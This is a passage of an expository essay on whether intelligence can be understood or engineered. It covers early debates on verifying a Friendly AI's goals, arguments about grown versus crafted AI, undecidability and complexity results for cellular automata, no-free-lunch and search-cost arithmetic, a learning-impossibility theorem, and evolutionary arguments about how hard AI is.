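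Another reader rewrote the post with "consciousness" in place of "intelligence" and asked why the new version was less convincing. Every intelligent creature we know of seems to be conscious, so perhaps builders had to understand consciousness too. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a perfectly good argument for someone trying to build an artificial consciousness. His answer holds only if builders can create intelligence without consciousness, which the reader thought would be surprising.

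### A mass of details

The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, also replied to the post. He and Yudkowsky were then debating whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson objected that some systems are "a mass of details", which nobody can master without mastering the details. He said that anyone who relies on future insights should ask how often such insights occur and how many AI would need.

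Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then whether someone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. He was right to separate the two questions, but a builder needs the answer to both to be yes.

In a post on the same day, Hanson addressed the second question with a numerical example. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, meaning the many small modular ones. Suppose researchers found twenty deep insights about architecture, each of which doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would improve it by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, and Hanson thought this was nowhere near enough for one project to overtake everyone else. His experience of AI research did not suggest that such insights were common. He had seen many variations on a few recycled architectures,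 in systems that had far too little content.

In the 2011 debate, Hanson gave the example of Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which had an elegant architecture and could modify itself, but whose improvement slowed and stopped. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough, and went on to build Cyc, a program with a vast store of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc counted against Hanson, because Lenat had put in the knowledge and Cyc still had not taken off. Hanson said that nobody had ever known how much knowledge it would take. That may be so, but it makes his view hard to test, since anyone can explain a failure by saying that the system needed more knowledge.

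Hanson's 2008 remark has held up better. He wrote that builders of an AI would have to find a way for it to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Developers have since done something like this by training language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which gives the models far more content than Lenat's staff could have entered by hand.

A reader of the 2008 post offered a more mathematical version of the objection, which is that there are few short programs and most long ones can't be compressed. There are 2ⁿ programs that are n bits long but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one in 500 of the longer programs can have an equivalent description at least ten bits shorter. If intelligence were a program picked at random, it would almost certainly have no compact theory. But intelligence has to work in a world with regularities that a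 program can exploit, so there is no reason to treat it as a random choice.

### Building a system and vouching for it

Yudkowsky's other claim is about *Friendly* AI, meaning AI that would reliably be good for people, and does not depend on how hard intelligence is to build. He told Loosemore in 2005 that it was not completely futile to work without knowing what you are doing, "because some technology does get built that way". But he had given up his earlier ideas of blind exploration because he wanted the AI he built to be Friendly.

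Wilson set out this position more fully in September 2005, giving his own views and, to a lesser extent, the Singularity Institute's. He wrote that it seemed entirely possible to build an AI using "emergence", given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and that he wished it weren't. The institute claimed that this was a really bad idea, because the result would probably be hostile to human goals.

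The institute wanted to know only that a system's optimisation targets, the outcomes it works towards, would stay within certain bounds. Wilson agreed that the task would be impossible if it required predicting much more than that, and he was happy for a system to have any amount of emergence inside those bounds.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, shows that a system's goals can be predictable even when its behaviour isn't. Its programmers could not predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they had written the code that evaluated positions, so they knew it would always try to win. The goals of a general intelligence would be harder to predict, because it might change them as it learned. Wilson demanded so much because he thought a system's goals would develop very unpredictably unless the builder tightly constrained them. He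 added that people who are confident something will work but have no technical argument for it are usually wrong.

He also separated the question of whether an AI's goals will stay the same from the question of which goals it should have. A proof that the goals never change would not be reassuring if the builder had chosen bad ones.

Loosemore called it a waste of time to look for absolute guarantees about a system whose global behaviour nobody can derive. But Wilson was asking for a guarantee about only one property, in a system the builder gets to choose. Conway's speed limit on diagonal travel holds for every pattern in the Game of Life, including those whose fate he could not predict. This shows that a system can be unpredictable in general and still permit a guarantee about one property, so Loosemore's argument doesn't establish that Wilson's guarantee is impossible. It does leave Wilson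 to show that the guarantee is possible, because a limit on speed is far simpler than a limit on what a learning system will try to achieve.

Wilson had no such proof. He thought verification was probably possible for systems with unlimited computing power, and that the critical question was whether any practical design could meet the same conditions. Those conditions made most of the powerful techniques he knew, including genetic algorithms and some kinds of neural network, difficult or impossible to use. He had come to believe that acceptable replacements existed, but offered this only as a personal opinion. He also admitted that neither Yudkowsky nor the institute had done much work on making the approach practical.

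Wilson and Loosemore agreed that no one could guarantee the goals of an AI that ran on a tangle of competing mechanisms. Loosemore concluded that builders should settle for weaker indications of safety, while Wilson concluded that they should avoid such designs. Wilson said that if verification proved impossible after a serious attempt, developers should perhaps use the best probabilistic methods available or try to increase human intelligence first. That would have brought him close to Loosemore's position.

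### How intelligible is intelligence?

By 2010, researchers connected with the institute had turned the dispute into a question about forecasting. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) asked what would follow if intelligence were more or less intelligible. They placed the AI pioneer John McCarthy at the end of the scale where a few principles are enough. McCarthy said that human-level AI might need "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the Manhattan Project coming after the conceptual breakthroughs. At the other end are psychologists who compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, with a separate tool for each problem our ancestors faced.

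They argued that a forecaster's position on this scale should affect several other predictions:

| Question | If intelligence is highly intelligible | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| How will human-level AI arrive? | Through a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning | Gradually |
| How will neuroscience help? | Researchers will see why the brain works and build AIs inspired by it before they can copy a whole brain | Builders will copy the brain's tricks without repeating evolution's costly search |
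| What will happen past the human level? | AIs will be much better than people at designing AI, so progress may be sudden | Progress will be more gradual |
| Can people make sure that an AI is safe? | Perhaps, because they may be able to design transparent systems | Designs will be black boxes, too complicated for proofs or advance control |

Some of their evidence was biological, such as the link between brain size and intelligence. Some came from culture and AI research, where they found both kinds of progress. The scientific method, a simple idea, made whole communities more effective, but so did a long series of particular inventions, such as potato farming and Arabic numerals. In AI, they contrasted Bayesian networks, a general way of reasoning about uncertain causes, with Google's PageRank, which they considered a special trick for ranking web pages.

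Salamon and colleagues also noted that, with infinite computing power, a program of fewer than 100 lines can learn to predict any data source at least as well as any computable predictor, once it has seen enough data. This suggests that AI design has some simple structure. But they acknowledged that the result leaves open whether any efficient program is equally general, and whether such a program would be simple. They concluded that the evidence weakly favoured intelligibility and called it extremely preliminary.

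The framework is useful because it connects predictions that people usually argue about separately. Its weakness is that it assumes a simple method produces a transparent system. Anyone can read the 100-line program, but what it learns could be as complicated as its data require. A builder might therefore understand the learning method completely and still be unable to vouch for the system it produces. The top and bottom rows of the table could then have opposite results.

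### "Grown" AIs and the restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, described roughly this situation in 2025. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. An essay on the book's website, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, says that the field has advanced by finding ways to "grow" AIs, while attempts to understand intelligence hit dead ends for years. Developers write the procedure that trains an AI, but not the machinery that results. The website's *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts this with traditional software, in which programmers craft the parts by hand.

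Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that people can understand intelligence, and they give four reasons:

- **The record of similar claims.** Vitalists believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life, and Lord Kelvin was still defending a "vital principle" in 1903. They were wrong.
- **Regularity.** The brains that chipped handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors without growing a new part for the purpose, so some general pattern must lie behind both.
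- **Missing levels of description.** Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and everyone knows something about why people act as they do, but little is known about the level between. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke again and again in the same words, which suggests that a stable calculation is waiting to be found there.
- **Progress so far.** Researchers can already say precisely what it means for one hypothesis to be simpler than another, or for evidence to support it. They also fully understand some AIs that surpass people in one field, such as Deep Blue.

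The first reason is weaker than it looks, because people remember the mysteries that scientists solved and can always describe the rest as not solved *yet*. The essay says it would be arrogant to claim that scientists will know little more about intelligence in a million years than in 2025. That is probably right, but a builder needs the knowledge much sooner. The handaxe argument is better, and counts strongly against the idea that intelligence has a separate trick for every task. But it doesn't rule out a simple way of learning that fills each brain with many details, which would also fit Hanson's view.

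The essay concedes something similar about language models. Perhaps nobody can give a short and complete description of how ChatGPT works, because the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand different places. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by comparing this to fire. No two logs burn alike, and we may never be able to say which fragment of wood will become the first ember to drift away, but people still came to understand what fire is and how to control it.

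Whether this is enough depends on what the understanding is for. Someone heating a house can ignore the individual embers, but someone who has to store hay nearby can't, though knowing how far an ember can travel may be enough. Wilson wanted a limit of that kind on an AI's goals. The analogy gives some hope that such a limit exists, but it doesn't provide a method for finding it.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, which the newsletter Understanding AI published in reply to the book, took Hanson's side of the older argument. It held that the difference between growing and crafting is more fundamental than Yudkowsky and Soares allow, and that some systems, including living organisms, are so complex that nobody will ever fully understand them. On this view, a superhuman AI would face the same limits when it tried to redesign life, which would make some of the book's scenarios less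 likely. But people would also be less likely to ever understand a grown AI well enough to vouch for it.

Between 2008 and 2025, the claim that people are unlikely to build a powerful AI without understanding it turned out to be wrong. The successful method most resembles the first of Yudkowsky's five proposals, which combined a big computer with neural networks, although it also relied heavily on training on huge amounts of data. He did not include that proposal in his list of routes that were sure to succeed eventually. He has since said that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity it took to produce systems that generalise.

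The argument now rests mainly on the claim about vouching. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares still thought AI looked more like alchemy than chemistry, because researchers lack the scientific insights they need. They say their warning would hold even if nobody could ever understand intelligence, because an AI that people can't understand could still kill them.

For Yudkowsky and Soares, whether intelligence can be understood matters mainly for what people should do after they have stopped the race to build superhuman AI. If it can be understood, researchers could in principle develop a mature science of it and learn to give an AI the goals they intend, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is nowhere near this. In 2005 the Singularity Institute hoped to reach that understanding first and build a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Twenty years later Yudkowsky, its co-founder, was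 asking everyone to stop trying to build superhuman AI until somebody has that understanding.

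## What has been proved about prediction and about search

Loosemore based his argument on the limits of mathematics, chiefly the many equations that nobody can solve. Since the 1930s, computer scientists have proved more exact results about what a program can predict and how much work a search requires. Many of these theorems cover every possible system of some kind, whereas someone building an intelligence needs only one system that works.

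### Questions that no program can always answer

A system is universal if, given the right starting state, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The Game of Life is universal because gliders can carry signals and collisions between them can act as logic gates. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the mathematics of games, reports that Paul Rendell has used Life to lay out a complete Turing machine, the simple idealised kind of computer that Alan Turing described in 1936.

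Turing used them to study the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. He proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

*Emergence Explained* shows how undecidability extends from programs to Life. Life can run a Turing machine, so a method that could always tell whether a Life pattern will settle into a fixed or repeating state would also solve the halting problem. Since no method can solve the halting problem, none can answer this question correctly for every Life pattern, which makes the question undecidable. Whether a population will ever die out completely is also undecidable.

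Rice's theorem is broader. As *More Really is Different* (2008) summarises it, every question about how a program's outputs depend on its inputs is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. So nobody can write a program that takes any AI's code and always reports correctly whether that AI will ever give a certain answer.

These results require an infinite board. A finite board has a finite number of states, so it must eventually repeat one, and *Game of Life on Graphs* (2021) points out that we can then determine what eventually happens to a pattern by running it for long enough. This may take a very long time, since even a ten-by-ten board has 2¹⁰⁰ states. *Playing Games with Algorithms* classes the question for finite boards as PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. Researchers expect such problems to take impractically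 long in the worst case, but nobody has proved it.

Undecidability also doesn't prevent us from predicting individual cases. We can work out a glider's future on an empty board by following it for four ticks, even though no method works for every pattern.

### Predicting a fixed number of ticks

Engineers seldom need to know what a system will do in the infinite future. They might instead ask whether a particular cell will be live after T ticks. Running the system for T ticks answers this, so the interesting question is whether there is a much faster way.

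Complexity theorists often study this by asking how much it would help to use many processors at once. The class P contains the problems that one computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NC contains those that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the size. Adding a list of numbers is in NC. If the list has a million numbers, half a million processors can add them in pairs, a quarter of a million can add the results in pairs, and so on until only the total remains after 20 rounds.

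A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel method. A fast parallel method for solving any P-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in P, which would make P equal to NC. Most researchers doubt that they are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

Fredkin's additive rule from the first section is easy to speed up. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven rounds of copying and shifting the board replace a million ticks. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives similar examples in which 20 steps produce the same result as a million, because a million has 20 binary digits.

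Other rules probably allow nothing like this. The simplest automata, which Wolfram studied, are single rows of cells. Each cell is on or off, and its next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) notes that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that prediction is P-complete for Rule 110.

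Prediction can also be P-complete for rules that look much more orderly. In the majority rule, each cell on a square grid takes whichever state is more common among itself and its four neighbours, so neighbouring cells tend to agree. In 1997 Cristopher Moore proved that prediction is P-complete for this rule in three or more dimensions, where one signal can pass over another. He conjectured that a fast parallel method exists in two dimensions, where signals have to cross. *The Two-Dimensional Majority Rule is P-Complete* (Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson, 2026) proved that no such method exists unless P equals NC. The proof encodes true and false in the timing of a signal. Both values activate a cell, but false activates it two time steps later, and this difference survives when two signals cross.

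Under the same rule, every starting pattern on an n-by-n grid whose edges wrap around either freezes or ends up alternating between two states, within a number of ticks proportional to n². A system's long-run behaviour can therefore be easy to predict even when the steps leading to it are hard to predict.

P-completeness makes a dramatic parallel speed-up unlikely, and even that depends on P and NC being different. It doesn't rule out a faster method on a single processor. Writers sometimes infer more from P-completeness than has been proved. For example, *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, concludes from the universality of Rule 110 that anyone who wants the state of a cell must simulate every step in sequence.

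Working out a cellular automaton's earlier states is harder than running it forwards. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, notes that for two-dimensional automata it is in general NP-complete to tell whether a given patch of cells can arise after just one tick. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. Running a proposed earlier state for one tick is enough to check it, but finding one that works may mean trying almost all the candidates. In Life, a configuration may have no earlier state at all. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved that for every n, some configuration in Life has a possible history n ticks long but none longer.

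This result is about the closest of these theorems to Loosemore's complaint that nobody can reason back from a wanted behaviour to its causes. But it concerns earlier states under a known rule, and Loosemore was concerned with finding the rule.

### How much of irreducibility is a theorem

Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is stronger than P-completeness because it rules out every kind of shortcut. Wolfram argued that no system can systematically outrun a universal system, because a universal system can emulate any other, including one designed to outrun it.

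One version of this is easy to prove with Turing's trick. Suppose a predictor could take any program and any number T and work out, in far fewer than T steps, what the program will have printed by step T. Then someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints something else before step T. So no predictor can be much faster than every program it is given. As with the halting problem, this rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't show which particular systems have shortcuts.

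Wolfram's bolder claim is that irreducibility is common, and here he relied on experiment and conjecture. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes by looking at the patterns they produce:

- **Class 1** settles into a uniform state.
- **Class 2** produces separate stable or repeating structures.
- **Class 3** looks chaotic.
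- **Class 4** produces complicated local structures, some of them long-lived.

He conjectured that class 4 automata are universal, and warned that the paper was "not intended as a rigorous mathematical treatment". In *A New Kind of Science* he based the claim on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. According to this principle, almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other system. If so, we can't expect to predict the behaviour of most systems that interest us faster than they produce it. But the principle is a hypothesis that nobody has derived from anything more basic.

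Nor has anyone proved that a particular system is irreducible in the strict sense. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) formally defined a process as irreducible if, roughly, every way of computing its nth state has to pass through something close to each of the earlier states. They proved that nobody can compute such a process faster than by simulating it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses this approach, acknowledges that nobody has proved that any function meets the definition, not even Rule 110.

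Rule 30 shows how hard such proofs are. When it starts from a single black cell, the column of cells directly below that cell looks random. Computing the column's nth cell directly takes about n² updates. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) asked whether anyone can find it with computational effort that grows more slowly than n. The rule fits on one line and people have studied it for decades, but *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (September 2026) still offers no lower bound on the effort.

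### Predicting less than everything

Wolfram concluded that the usual methods of theoretical science can't work on irreducible systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replied that this assumes scientists want to predict every detail. Physicists usually want only coarse-grained information.

They tested the idea on all 256 elementary rules by grouping the cells into blocks of N and giving each block a label that discards some of the detail. They then checked whether the labels N ticks later depend only on the current labels. If so, the labels form a smaller automaton with its own rule, which anyone can run instead of the original. They accepted only exact matches that hold for every starting row.

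Rule 146 is an example. It looks random and belongs to Wolfram's class 3. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and labelled a block black only if all three cells were black. The labels then follow Rule 128, in which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black.

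We can check this by hand. Three adjacent cells that are black after a tick depend on five cells before it. If the first three of those five were white-white-black, the next overlapping trio would begin white-black, and no trio that begins this way makes a black cell. If they were black-white-white, the next trio would have to be white-white-black, so the last trio would begin white-black. All five must therefore have been black. This means that a run of three or more black cells can only come from a run two cells longer. Over three ticks, a block of three must come from nine black cells, which are three adjacent black blocks, as Rule 128 requires.

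Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules with this method. They did not know whether they had failed on the other 16, which include Rule 30, for a deep reason or because they lacked computing power.

The finding refutes the idea that if the parts behave irreducibly, nothing about the whole can be predicted. Its usefulness to an engineer is less clear. The forecast for Rule 146 is only that solid black runs shrink by a cell at each end with every step, and once they have gone, it gives no information about the random-looking pattern that remains. The result for Rule 110, the only elementary rule known to be universal, is weaker still. One of its coarse-grainings tracks the sequence 01010, which can appear in the starting row but is never produced by the rule, so the prediction is that the sequence will be gone after the first step.

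Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, has a better example. It uses a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. The automaton's inventors had left some of its rules unspecified, and the paper completes them so that cells keep their state in those cases. The coarse-grained version has four states, never changes, and correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure. The paper also gives numerical evidence that almost all automata can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, though much of it concerns trivial cases like the vanishing sequence in Rule 110.

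So a universal system can have predictable large-scale features, but we can't choose which ones. To vouch for an AI, someone needs its goals to be among the predictable features.

### Ordinary computers are universal too

Every major programming language is universal, so Turing's results apply to ordinary software. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) observes that programmers don't usually worry about this, because the programs they write normally halt, and obviously so. For example, a loop that counts down from a positive integer to zero must finish, even though the halting problem is undecidable for programs in general. Worst-case theorems describe the hardest programs anyone could write, but programmers can choose to write programs that are easier to analyze.

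The hardness proofs are examples of design. To show that the majority rule is hard to predict, Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson had to build circuit components out of it. Their wire is a channel one cell wide between two checkerboard strips, each two cells wide. They also designed AND gates, OR gates, signal duplicators and crossings, and proved what each one does. Rendell did something similar in Life. People know that these systems are unpredictable in general because designers have made them do exactly what the designers wanted. This counts against the argument from universality that nobody can engineer the global behaviour of such a system.

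It doesn't refute Loosemore's argument, though. The designers kept their signals in separate channels and fixed when each would arrive, which is how programmers avoid interactions that are hard to follow. A system that learns from an open environment determines part of its own structure, and its builder may not be able to restrict it to structures that people can understand. No theorem about all automata can settle whether such a restriction is possible for a particular design.

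Rice's theorem is similarly compatible with Wilson's hope of proving that an AI's goals stay within bounds. The theorem rules out a general procedure that can check this for every program, but Wilson wanted to choose a design that makes a proof possible.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a "no free lunch" theorem that is discouraging for people who would rather search for a design than derive one. It covers searches that test designs from a finite set one at a time, without repeats, where each design has a score. Averaged over every possible way of assigning the scores, all such searches do equally well, including picking at random.

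Three designs stand in a row, and each either works (1) or fails (0), so there are eight possible worlds, few enough to check them all. A simple searcher always tests design 1 and then design 2. A cleverer one also starts with design 1, but tests its neighbour, design 2, only if design 1 works, and otherwise tests design 3.

| World (designs 1, 2, 3) | Working designs the plodder finds | Working designs the cleverer searcher finds |
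|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 111 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **8** |

The totals are equal because, when all eight worlds are equally likely, testing design 1 gives no information about the other two.

Now suppose that neighbouring designs tend to behave alike, so that working and failing designs never alternate along the row. That rules out 010 and 101. Across the six remaining worlds, the plodder finds six working designs in total and the cleverer searcher finds seven. The advantage comes entirely from the similarity between neighbours, which suits the cleverer searcher's method.

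The real world is full of such regularities, so the theorem doesn't rule out a successful search there. Salamon and colleagues concluded that if one kind of general intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share some general regularity. They also suggested asking how much of human success comes from being tuned to our particular surroundings.

A searcher doesn't need a theory of the world before starting, because a search method can suit the world without anyone knowing why. Evolution works when slightly altered copies of a successful organism are often successful too, and this condition held long before anyone could have known about it.

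### Trying every program

The most general blind search tries every possible program, starting with the shortest. If some program solves the problem and we can recognise success, this search will eventually find it.

There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, as many as there are patterns in the ten-by-ten box, so testing a billion per second would again take about 40 trillion years. Testing all the shorter programs would take about as long again. Yet 100 bits can hold only about 12 characters of ordinary text, and each extra character multiplies the testing time by 256.

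Running the programs adds to the computation required. A searcher can't wait for each one to finish, because some never will and no method can always tell which. In the 1970s Leonid Levin got around this by running the programs in turns and giving each one a share of the time that halves with every extra bit of length. If the right program is 100 bits long and needs a million steps, the whole search takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁶, or 1.3 × 10³⁶, steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps per second would need 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe.

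Salamon and colleagues mention a more refined scheme, published by Marcus Hutter in 2002, that finds and runs a nearly optimal program for any problem in a well-defined class. Its running time is at most five times the best provable bound, plus a constant. The constant is "impractically large" because it includes the time spent searching. Mathematicians can ignore it because it doesn't grow with the size of the input, but in practice it would take up all the running time.

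These results nearly settle one of the four questions from the first section. If a program for general intelligence exists and we have a test for it, search can find it without any theory of how it works. Nobody knows how long the shortest such program is, but if it is even a few hundred bits long, nobody will ever find it by enumeration.

### Stepping stones

The cost changes completely if a search can keep partial successes. Suppose that a design needs five features, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up in any trial, independently of the others. If the design is worthless until it has all five, the chance of success per trial is

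$$\left(\frac{1}{1000}\right)^5 = 10^{-15},$$

so the search needs about 10¹⁵ trials on average. If instead each feature is useful as soon as it appears, and the search can keep it and go on to the next, each takes about 1,000 trials and the whole design takes about 5,000. At one trial per second, the first search lasts 32 million years and the second less than an hour and a half.

Most real problems probably lie somewhere in between, with some features useful alone and others useful only together.

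| Features that must appear together | Features the search can keep one at a time | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3 | About 1 million |
| 3 | 2 | About 1 billion |
| 4 | 1 | About 1 trillion |
| 5 | None | 10¹⁵ |

Nearly all the trials in a search go to finding the largest group of features that must appear together. The total number of features matters much less. A design with 500 features that a search can collect one at a time would need about 500,000 trials, half as many as a design with a single pair that must appear together.

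The disagreement about Loosemore's missing 1% is better put as whether its mechanisms help individually or only together. He expected the search for it to take a planet-sized computer, which would make sense if several odd mechanisms are useless until all of them are present. If each helps a little by itself, the search could take fairly little computation. Neither his argument from complex systems nor the arithmetic shows which is true.

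The search that needs little computation also depends on two conditions. First, some test must detect partial success. A test for movement does not detect that a glider missing its cell at (3,1) is nearly complete. Second, a feature that helps now must not get in the way of a later one. Experimenters have observed searches progress through such intermediate steps in populations of digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate.

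A designer who partly understands the problem can add stepping stones by rewarding the right kinds of partial progress. Even a modest theory could therefore avoid an enormous amount of search, though it would be far too weak to derive the design.

### A theorem about learning from human behaviour

In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published the Ingenia theorem. According to the theorem, learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning no practical method can do it in general. They concluded that machine learning cannot produce a human-like AI.

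*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply to them, sets out the formal problem. A learner sees examples, each of which pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, drawn from some distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that count as human-like in situation s. The learner must find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

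$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it when situations have size n. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The learner doesn't have to produce such a program every time, and its chance of doing so may shrink within the same limit. For example, if 10 of 1,000 behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, the program needs to succeed only 2% of the time.

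The theorem looks very strong because this standard is so low. Its proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which either a short program reproduces the examples perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to tell which. In 2022, Shuichi Hirahara showed that this kind of problem is intractable under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP) have no efficient solution. An efficient learner would solve it, because we could run the learner on the examples, test its program on fresh ones, and conclude that a short program fits if the learner's program beat chance. Under the same assumption, then, no efficient learner exists.

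The argument's weak point is its assumption about the distribution of examples. It needs a learner that copes with whatever examples a hard instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs* objects that nothing justifies treating human behaviour as if it were that arbitrary. If people answered every question with a bit of its encryption under a secret key, a short program would reproduce their behaviour perfectly, but with good encryption no practical learner could discover that program from examples. The theorem covers such people, but real human behaviour comes from one particular source, which may be far easier to learn.

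The reply also argues that a repaired proof would face two obstacles, which are defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for each learning method's bias towards certain kinds of pattern. Other impossibility claims, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's, would have to do the same. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, in which no learner can handle every possible world but learners only need to handle ours.

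Language models also count against the broad conclusion, because they learn from examples to predict human writing far better than chance. A defender of the theorem could answer that writing is only part of human behaviour, and that the theorem is about how the computation required grows as situations become larger. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it means the theorem sets no definite limit for situations of the size people deal with.

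### What the hardness results assume

Theorems like van Rooij's depend on unproved assumptions about hardness. Hers holds only if NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, and the P-completeness results matter only if P and NC differ. The undecidability of the halting problem, the no-free-lunch theorem and the count of 100-bit programs need no such assumptions.

Experts can also misjudge which problems are hard. Moore expected the two-dimensional majority rule to be easy to predict with parallel computation. Almost three decades later, Montealegre and Ríos-Wilson proved a result implying that it probably isn't.

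No one has proved whether P equals NP, which is a general version of the question of whether finding a solution is harder than checking one. If P equals NP, then whenever we can check a design of limited size in polynomial time, we can also find one in polynomial time, if one exists. Most researchers think P does not equal NP. Even if they are right, that would show only that some searches are hard, and a search for intelligence might not be one of them.

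## What the evolution of intelligence shows

Natural selection produced human brains through a process that involves no understanding, so it must be possible to arrive at general intelligence without a theory of it. One success is enough to show this, so the conclusion is about as secure as the theory of evolution itself. Yudkowsky accepted the argument when he wrote that simulated evolution would eventually work. But we can't learn from one success how many attempts it took or what resources they required.

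People who use the argument usually draw a stronger conclusion from it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1976 that the intelligence of living things should give engineers great confidence that they can soon produce intelligence too. He compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. In 2010 Chalmers gave the argument two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

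Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second premise contains two assumptions. One is that human-level intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, so a planet with life has a reasonable chance of developing it. The other is that engineers can match evolution, either by finding their own solution or by running evolution again on fast enough computers. Confidence that engineers will find their own solution needs support from outside biology. We can at least try to estimate how much computation rerunning evolution would take.

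### What a selection effect can hide

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't rule out that it is very hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two possible universes. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. In the other, workable designs are so rare that human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both universes, everyone who asks how hard intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

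Moravec's comparison with flight is weak here because human-level intelligence, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once, and it had to evolve for anyone to ask about it. Flight evolved several times, and people could have existed to study evolution even if flight had never evolved.

The selection effect doesn't weaken the basic existence argument, because even a rare success shows that evolution can produce intelligence. It does change how much computation a search is likely to need. If evolution produces intelligence on one in a million planets with life, an engineer who repeats the process should expect to simulate about a million planets.

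Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main views with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as though someone had picked you at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in a low-numbered room after heads but had only a 1% chance of it after tails, so the probability of heads is

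$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. Because tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, this evidence cancels the first effect and makes heads and tails equally likely.

Under the first assumption, our existence favours neither universe, because every civilisation in both finds that it evolved. Under the second, it favours the easy universe by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any biological evidence anyone could collect. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

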